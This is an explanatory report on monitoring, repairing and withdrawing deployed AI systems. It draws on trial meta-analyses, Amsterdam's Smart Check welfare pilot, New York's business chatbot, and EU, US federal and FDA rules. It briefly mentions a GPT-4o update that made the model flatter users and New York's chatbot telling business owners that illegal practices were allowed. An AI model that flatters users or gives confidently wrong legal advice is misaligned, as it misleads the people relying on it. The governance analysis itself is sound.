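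The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made it more productive. Participants in a separate UK government trial with 20,000 civil servants reported saving 26 minutes a day, but this was their own estimate. Time saved on slides helps little if a colleague has to correct them. An office could get more from its licences by encouraging staff to use Copilot for summaries and by testing newer versions on spreadsheets before recommending them for that work.

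### When do people with AI beat both alone?

Most of these trials compare people who have AI with people who don't. A deployer may also want to know whether the AI would do better without the person. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

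| Comparison | Average difference (g) |
|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| Same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| Same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

So AI usually helped people, but on average the combination did worse than the person or the AI, whichever was better alone. The same happened in the diagnosis example at the start of this section, where the clinicians alone got 800 diagnoses right, the tool alone got 900, and the two together got 850. The two together did worse than the tool alone because the clinicians rejected half of its good corrections. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it.

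The type of task mattered too. On decision tasks, such as classifying images, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.27). On creative tasks, such as writing, they did slightly better (+0.19), but that result was not statistically significant, and only about a tenth of the measurements came from such tasks. The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so few of them involved modern chat assistants.

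Newer experiments mostly agree about decisions. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76%, and doctors with their usual resources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors with their usual resources. The gap between the models alone and people using them was far wider in Bean and colleagues' trial with the public.

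Creative work looks more promising. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), a meta-analysis of 28 studies, found that people working with AI were more creative than people working alone (g = 0.27), while AI alone and people alone were about equal. This suggests that people working with AI can do better than either alone. However, the ideas people produced with AI were much more alike.

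How people and AI combine their answers may matter more than the type of task. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) statistically merged doctors' diagnoses of 2,133 written cases with those of five language models. The mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models. The doctors and models hadn't seen each other's answers, so each kept their own knowledge and made their own mistakes. When a doctor reads the AI's answer first, the two are more likely to make the same mistake. A clinic could preserve some of this benefit by having doctors record a diagnosis before they see the AI's, though this would take some time.

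As models improve, AI alone will more often outperform a person working alone, and people will find it harder, on average, to improve on the AI's results. A person may still be needed to examine the patient, explain the decision or take legal responsibility for it. In those cases, the useful comparison is between that person working with AI and the same person working without it.

### How long does a trial result last?

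A conventional trial can take several years from design to publication, as Fosset and colleagues note, but developers now replace their models within months. Even Google's eight-week trial in Sierra Leone spanned two models, because an update arrived in November 2025 and pupils used the new model for the last three weeks. Google allowed the update because ordinary classrooms would also get it. The trial's estimate is therefore an average across both models, in a mixture that no school can now reproduce exactly.

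How well an old result applies today depends partly on why the tool failed. If its model made mistakes, a better model may fix the problem, so the Excel result from late 2024 deserves little weight today. If people didn't open the tool or didn't know what to ask, a better model may help much less. Pupils in Tennessee kept ignoring Khanmigo through two school years. Improvements can also create new failures, because people who see an assistant make a mistake every day will probably keep checking it, but may stop if it makes one a month.

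The comparison group changes as well. Maryland's students could use other AI tools whether or not their instructor had the university's assistant, so the trial measured the effect of adding one more chatbot to the tools students already had. METR can no longer easily find programmers willing to work without AI. Within a few years, hardly anyone may normally work without AI, and a trial that compares a tool with no AI would be relevant to few employers. Comparing two tools, or two ways of using the same one, will often be more useful.

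Researchers can design trials that add new models without starting over. *StudentBench* adds AI tutors as they become available and randomly assigns students among them, with the human tutors and the untutored group as common comparisons. The researchers still have to compare each tutor's students with others who took part at about the same time, because later recruits may be better or worse prepared. They also test each tutor separately without correcting for the number of tests, so as more tutors are added, some may be judged equivalent to human tutors by chance.

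Repeating a full trial for every version is rarely practical. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the 5% level, a trial needs about 16/d² people in each group. Detecting an effect as large as the one in Sierra Leone would take about 240 people per group, and one as large as Tennessee's would take about 4,400. Trials that assign whole classes rather than individuals would need more. Two successive versions of a model may differ by less than either of these effects.

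Monitoring can provide some of the evidence missing between trials, provided that it covers more than the model's accuracy. Fosset and colleagues, writing about tools that predict patients' risks, distinguish between tracking the model's performance, tracking patients' outcomes, and running trials to find out what the tool causes. A model can stay accurate but stop helping patients, for instance if clinicians change how they work and no longer act on its alerts. Outcomes can also improve for reasons unrelated to the tool. A clinic like Penda's could track how often clinicians open the advice, how often they follow it and how often it is right. If all three stay about the same after a new version is introduced, the old trial is still a reasonable guide. If clinicians start following twice as much of the advice, the clinic needs a new comparison because the trial tested a different way of working.

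## When should a deployed system be narrowed, repaired or withdrawn, and who decides?

After monitoring or a trial produces a result, a deployer can keep the system as it is, limit what it does, repair it, return to an earlier version or stop using it. The choice is easier if the deployer has already written down which results would be unacceptable, because by the time the results arrive, people have put money and reputation into the system and may find reasons to give it longer.

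### Setting limits before launch

Some organisations start without such a plan. Participants in workshops run by Rao and colleagues wanted thresholds that would trigger a review or a correction. They were also unsure what to do after detecting an anomaly and who could act on it. A useful plan names, for each measure, a limit, a response, the person responsible and a deadline.

One measure may need two limits. The imagined hospital tool normally catches 80% of the patients who deteriorate. Suppose the hospital reviews the tool after every 100 deteriorations, investigates if it caught fewer than 75, and pauses the alerts if it caught fewer than 65. A tool whose true sensitivity is still 80% would fall below 75 by chance in about 9% of reviews. That rate is acceptable for starting an investigation but too high for pausing the alerts. The same tool would fall below 65 in about one review in 7,000.

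Some events should stop a system the first time they happen. If the tool attaches one patient's blood results to another patient's record, the hospital should pause the tool that day and look for the cause afterwards.

### Matching the response to the cause

A bad figure can have several causes, and the right response to one may be wrong for another. The table applies this to the hospital tool.

| Finding | Cause that staff confirm | Response |
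|---|---|---|
| Alerts double overnight | The laboratory changed its units | Pause the alerts, repair the data feed and recalculate the scores |
| Correct alerts fall from 40% to 20% | Treatment now prevents many deteriorations | Keep the tool and correct the figure |
| Only 6% of alerts are right on one ward | Few patients there deteriorate | Raise the alert threshold or stop using the tool on that ward |
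| The tool misses more patients over 80 | The model suits younger patients better | Have nurses assess older patients themselves while the developer retrains the model |
| Errors rise the day after an update | The new version is worse | Return to the earlier version |
| A simple score does equally well | The tool never suited the problem | Withdraw it |

Raising the alert threshold is quick and reduces false alerts, but the tool will miss more patients, so the hospital should recalculate the net benefit first. Sending hard cases to people can reduce both kinds of error. The tool makes 140 errors per 1,000 patients. Suppose 150 of those patients have scores close to the threshold and account for 70 of the errors. If nurses assess those 150 patients and misjudge 15, the total falls from 140 errors to 85. This works only if the errors cluster near the threshold. A model that is confidently wrong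 will make many of its errors far from the threshold, among patients the nurses don't assess.

A repair creates a new version, which needs its own tests and a new count of errors. Returning to an earlier version is faster, as OpenAI found when it reversed a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter users, but the earlier version has to be available and still work with current data. If a hospital rents a model, the supplier may have retired the earlier version. Withdrawing a system also takes preparation, because nurses who have relied on it for two years may be out of practice with the method it replaced.

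### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

Amsterdam prepared for this kind of decision more carefully than most public bodies. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check, a model to help decide which welfare applications to investigate. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) explains that investigators can request bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes, and that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted fewer investigations, with errors found in a larger share of them, and less bias than its caseworkers showed.

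The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefit claims, but not gender, nationality or age. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes as a weakness that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on welfare.

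Before using the model on anyone, the city tested it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts investigated the flagged cases again, with no consequences for the applicants. To judge fairness, the city compared the percentage of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. The original model wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch citizenship and 13.7% of those with it.

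Another reasonable measure gave the opposite result. Among the people the model flagged, 33% of the non-Dutch and 40% of the Dutch had done nothing that warranted investigation, so a flag against a Dutch citizen was more likely to be wrong. The results differed because the model flagged 53% of non-Dutch applicants and 35% of Dutch ones, and a larger share of the non-Dutch were labelled in the data as worth investigating. When groups differ in this way, an imperfect model generally cannot satisfy both measures. The city chose to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly.

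The city then changed the weights of the training cases. Among cases worth investigating, it gave less weight to those of applicants with a non-Western nationality and more to those of applicants with a Western one. It did the reverse for cases not worth investigating. The bias by nationality largely disappeared in the tests. *Researchworthiness*, the model's public entry in the Algorithm Register, stated before the results were in that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did and judged applications better than staff.

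In the 2023 live pilot, the model processed nearly 1,600 applications. The journalists who investigated it report quite different results from those in the tests.

| | Original model in tests | Reweighted model in tests | Reweighted model in the live pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Roughly equal | Dutch |
| More often wrongly flagged, by sex | Men, by 14% | City did not try to correct this | Women, by 22% |
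| Finding cases worth investigating | Not the deciding issue | 20% more accurate than caseworkers | No better than caseworkers |
| Number of investigations | Not the deciding issue | Fewer expected | More |

Lighthouse Reports thinks the alert threshold was probably too low. That would explain the extra investigations and would have been easy to fix. The reversed bias is harder to explain. The analysis also found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag parents, a group the city had not checked.

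The city's own account, on openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. According to it, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer people wrongly flagged, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts cannot both be right about performance, and the journalists' is more detailed. But the pilot's small size may explain why the city called the evidence of bias inconclusive. If 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the relative gap would be 22%. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.

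In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not rule out discrimination. The project team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. The city council later supported the alderman.

No pilot could have met a requirement of certainty. Even if two equally large groups had the same error rate, near 10%, the city would have needed about 14,000 applications to show that the gap between them was no larger than one percentage point. Another 12 months at the pilot's pace would have brought the total to about 8,000 at most. A better rule would have stated in advance how large a gap the city would accept and how many cases it needed to measure that gap.

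Stopping was still defensible because, on the journalists' figures, the model did not improve accuracy, and it had a bias that nobody could explain. But the city had set a condition for replacing the old process and none for continuing to use it. It went back to caseworkers, who, by its own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on their biases.

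### New York's business chatbot

New York City had far clearer evidence of a fault and took almost two years to act on it. In October 2023, the city launched a chatbot to help business owners find and follow its rules. The NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (2023) described it as a pilot. In March 2024, reporters from two non-profit newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, asked the chatbot questions about city law. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that it wrongly said employers could take a cut of workers' tips and landlords could refuse tenants with housing vouchers, and that it failed to give the correct minimum wage.

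The city left the chatbot running. THE CITY (2024) reported that within days the chatbot's web page described it more prominently as "a beta product" and told users not to treat its answers as legal advice, but the chatbot was still encouraging illegal behaviour. The administration said it would fix the problems. Staff improved some answers and appeared to limit the questions the chatbot would accept.

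For a time, therefore, the city kept the chatbot running with a narrower scope. Restricting the questions was sensible in principle, but in its warning the city asked users to check answers they had come to the chatbot to avoid looking up. Narrowing also works only if the remaining part is reliable, and the city published no error rate for the questions it still allowed. In March 2025 it widened the chatbot's scope to cover city services in general. The NYC Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found in December that the chatbot was still in beta testing and did not consistently give accurate answers.

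OpenAI set a better example of narrowing a system when it withdrew ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality and left the rest of ChatGPT in use. That personality was the main source of ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, although withdrawing it did not end the habit on its own.

New York shut down its chatbot for a different reason. In January 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, faced a $12 billion budget gap and suggested cutting the chatbot to save money. He called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down and posted a notice that the beta test had ended. With a limit on wrong answers, the city could have made the same decision in spring 2024. Staff could have written 100 questions with settled legal answers, set a minimum score and run the test after every update.

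In August 2026, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (McDonough, 2026) reported that New York City had only partly adopted recommendations that state auditors made in 2023. In October, the city proposed rules for other organisations' chatbots. According to *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026), businesses would have to tell customers when customer service is automated and let them speak to a person, and the systems would have to avoid giving irrelevant or incorrect answers.

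### Who can see a problem and who can act on it

The reporters could see the chatbot's mistakes, but the city officials who could switch it off left it running. People who notice a system's mistakes often lack the authority to shut it down.

| | Usually sees | Can usually decide |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, its training records and, if it hosts the model, traffic from many customers | Whether to release, repair or withdraw a version for everyone |
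| Deployer | Its own cases, staff and outcomes | Which cases to include, where to set thresholds and whether to stop its own use |
| Regulator | What the law makes organisations report, and what it asks for | Whether to order a correction, restriction or recall within its powers |
| Outside researcher | Public outputs, public records and any data that others share | What to publish |

A deployer may not know that its system has changed. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, point out that when a company retrains its general-purpose model, a medical product built on that model may behave differently even though the hospital has done nothing. They recommend that the purchase contract cover the supply of technical documents, because the customer may have no other way to get them later. The contract should also require notice of changes to the model and allow time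 to test them.

Outside researchers depend on the cooperation of the system's owner. Amsterdam could not lawfully give journalists data on individual applicants, so the journalists designed tests, and the city ran them and returned totals for each group. Lighthouse Reports found this process slow and had to trust the city's figures. It also noticed that the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. Lighthouse Reports still considers the arrangement a possible model for checking public systems without exposing personal data. The arrangement can reveal faults that the owner did not look for, as it did when the journalists found the bias against parents.

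Another option is to have people outside the team that builds and runs a system assess it regularly, before anything goes wrong. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) propose a method for this in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. The assessors use a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage, interview those people, score the work against good practice and recommend improvements. The researchers tried the method on a document-tagging tool at a large company and a housing-allocation tool at a public agency, and interviewed six experts. They report early evidence that it is usable and finds problems specific to each system, but they have not yet tested whether it improves systems over time. The assessors have no power to stop a system, so their report needs to reach somebody who can.

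### What the law requires

The EU AI Act, which calls the developer a provider, applies its main monitoring duties to high-risk systems. These include many medical devices and the systems public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits.

- **Article 26** requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities.
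- **Article 72** requires providers to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan.
- **Article 73** requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them and within 10 days if someone has died. Medical devices have their own reporting rules, so for them this article covers only breaches of fundamental rights.

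Most of these duties have little practical force yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. Article 26 now applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as decisions on benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The postponement does not cover the chapter containing Articles 72 and 73, but those articles concern only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems start on the later dates. Khan and Saeed add that the European Commission may now limit some of the Act's requirements for products where other EU laws provide equal protection.

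Under these rules, Amsterdam would probably have been both provider and deployer of Smart Check, because it built the model itself. A chatbot like New York's would probably not count as high-risk. Its owner would have to tell people they were talking to a machine, but the three articles would not require the owner to monitor the chatbot's answers.

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued Memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for US federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI. An AI system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to introduce minimum practices, including testing before deployment, continuing monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. They must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a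 waiver. Limited pilots can be exempt from some of these requirements. The memorandum does not bind cities, so it never applied to New York's chatbot.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers get some repairs authorised in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, a plan might allow a company to retrain a sepsis model on a hospital's records as long as the model's sensitivity on a fixed test stays above a stated figure. A significant change outside the plan would still need a new application.

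The FDA's rules on performance in real use are looser. The agency requires reports of harm and malfunctions and can order surveillance of particular devices, but it does not generally require manufacturers to measure whether an AI device remains accurate after release. In September 2025, it asked the public how manufacturers and hospitals should measure this.

### Why a finding may lead to nothing

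Legal duties help only if the people who must act learn about the problem. Rao and colleagues describe a poorly developed system for sharing information, in which developers may not know how customers use their models and customers cannot inspect them. Their workshop participants saw little incentive to report incidents, and much of the relevant information is proprietary. A company that discloses a fault may lose customers to a competitor that has the same fault but does not disclose it.

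Participants also said that customers may not want to pay for monitoring and that qualified staff are hard to hire. One complained that an organisation can take months to approve even a field study exempt from the usual ethics rules. These are opinions rather than measurements. In New York, the mayor knew about the faults within days, so lack of information was not the main obstacle. The city had no limit that would have forced a decision, and it had publicly promoted the chatbot as the first of its kind.

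Sharing more data will not help if people draw the wrong conclusions from it. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often treat records collected for regulators as fair comparisons between systems. Its main example is driverless cars. California had companies report disengagements, events in which a test car stopped driving itself or a person took over. If one company reports 10 disengagements over 100,000 motorway miles and another reports 30 over 100,000 miles in city centres, the figures do not show which car is safer.

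Lin and colleagues identify four mismatches that can invalidate such a comparison:

- **Construct.** The event in the records differs from the quality that people want to judge. A company may report few disengagements because its test drivers are slow to take over.
- **Exposure.** A system with more users or miles has more chances to fail.
- **Domain.** The systems work in different conditions.
- **Capture.** Organisations define, notice and record events differently.

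Researchers have proposed an "evaluation contract", a written statement of what a comparison is meant to measure, in which conditions, against what, and how the data was collected. This would make weak comparisons easier to spot, but it doesn't set out how closely two systems' conditions must match, and the researchers have not tested it in practice. They also recognise that the operator usually has the best data, including the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate, but has an interest in the result. They therefore want operators to publish their methods and, where feasible, let others repeat the analysis.

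Their argument applies more to comparisons than to decisions to stop or repair a system. Waymo's 19 illegal passes of school buses in Austin were enough reason to demand a repair, and a regulator can act on such a count without knowing whether human drivers do better.

### Does monitoring excuse early release?

Some critics think a promise to monitor makes it too easy to release a system before it is ready, and turns the public into test subjects. New York's chatbot is a good example. The Markup (2024) quotes a contractor who said the team had treated concerns as something to work through, but "not as a means to slow things down". After the errors became public, the administration defended the chatbot by saying it would improve, while business owners who followed its advice risked breaking the law.

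Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, objected to any testing of Smart Check on real people. In March 2022, a council of welfare recipients and their representatives had asked the city to stop. It argued that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. People who need welfare cannot easily go elsewhere to avoid such a test.

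The usual reply is that some faults appear only in use, however thorough the testing. Smart Check seems to support this. The city had tested for bias, consulted experts and corrected the model, but then found a different bias in the live pilot. Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits AI systems, told the journalists that any solution will need trial and error, and that mistakes are a cost "you have to pay".

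But the reply justifies testing on new cases, which need not affect the people involved. Amsterdam's experts had already reviewed flagged applications with no consequences for the applicants. The city could have repeated the exercise on the 2023 applications and would probably have found much the same bias. Such a test has limits, because staff may behave differently when their decisions count, and a full investigation intrudes on people even if they cannot lose their benefits. The reply does not excuse New York, where reporters found the faults by asking ordinary questions that the city could have asked before launch.

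The case for learning from live use weakens further when a harm cannot be undone. An agency can repay money it wrongly withheld, but it may not be able to repair the damage done in the meantime. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which involved an algorithm that created risk profiles, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years. The Pulitzer Center reports that this put families into debt and pushed some into poverty.

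A small release limits such harm but cannot eliminate it. Suppose a system handles 50,000 cases a day and seriously harms one person in 10,000. Staff learn of each harm after 30 days, and they need to see three before they recognise the pattern and stop the system.

| | Full release | Release to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| People harmed per day | 5 | 0.05 |
| Time until staff know of three | About 31 days | About 90 days |
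| People harmed by then | About 153 | 4 or 5 |

The small release prevents about 97% of the harm. But if staff learn of the fault only by seeing people harmed, at least three people must be harmed before they learn of it, even in a very small release. Where even one such case would be unacceptable, the developer needs evidence before release from simulations, silent running or strict limits on what the system can do. If it cannot get enough evidence, it should not release the system for that use. Monitoring can still serve as a second safeguard after release.

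A developer cannot switch off a model whose weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) are public, because anyone can download and run it. One participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues ran called these models "impossible to retract". The developer can publish a corrected version, but people can keep using the faulty one, and the developer may never learn what they do with it. The developer therefore cannot rely on withdrawing the model if problems appear after release.

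A developer could offer a model through its own service for some months, repair the faults that users find, and only then publish the weights. This would reveal many faults that appear in ordinary use, but before publication the developer would still have to test what people can do after retraining the model to remove its safeguards.

Public weights can make the decision easier for a deployer. A hospital that runs its own copy of a model can keep the exact version it tested, let outside researchers examine that version, and return to it if an update goes wrong. It can also stop using the model on its own patients, although nobody can withdraw the model everywhere.
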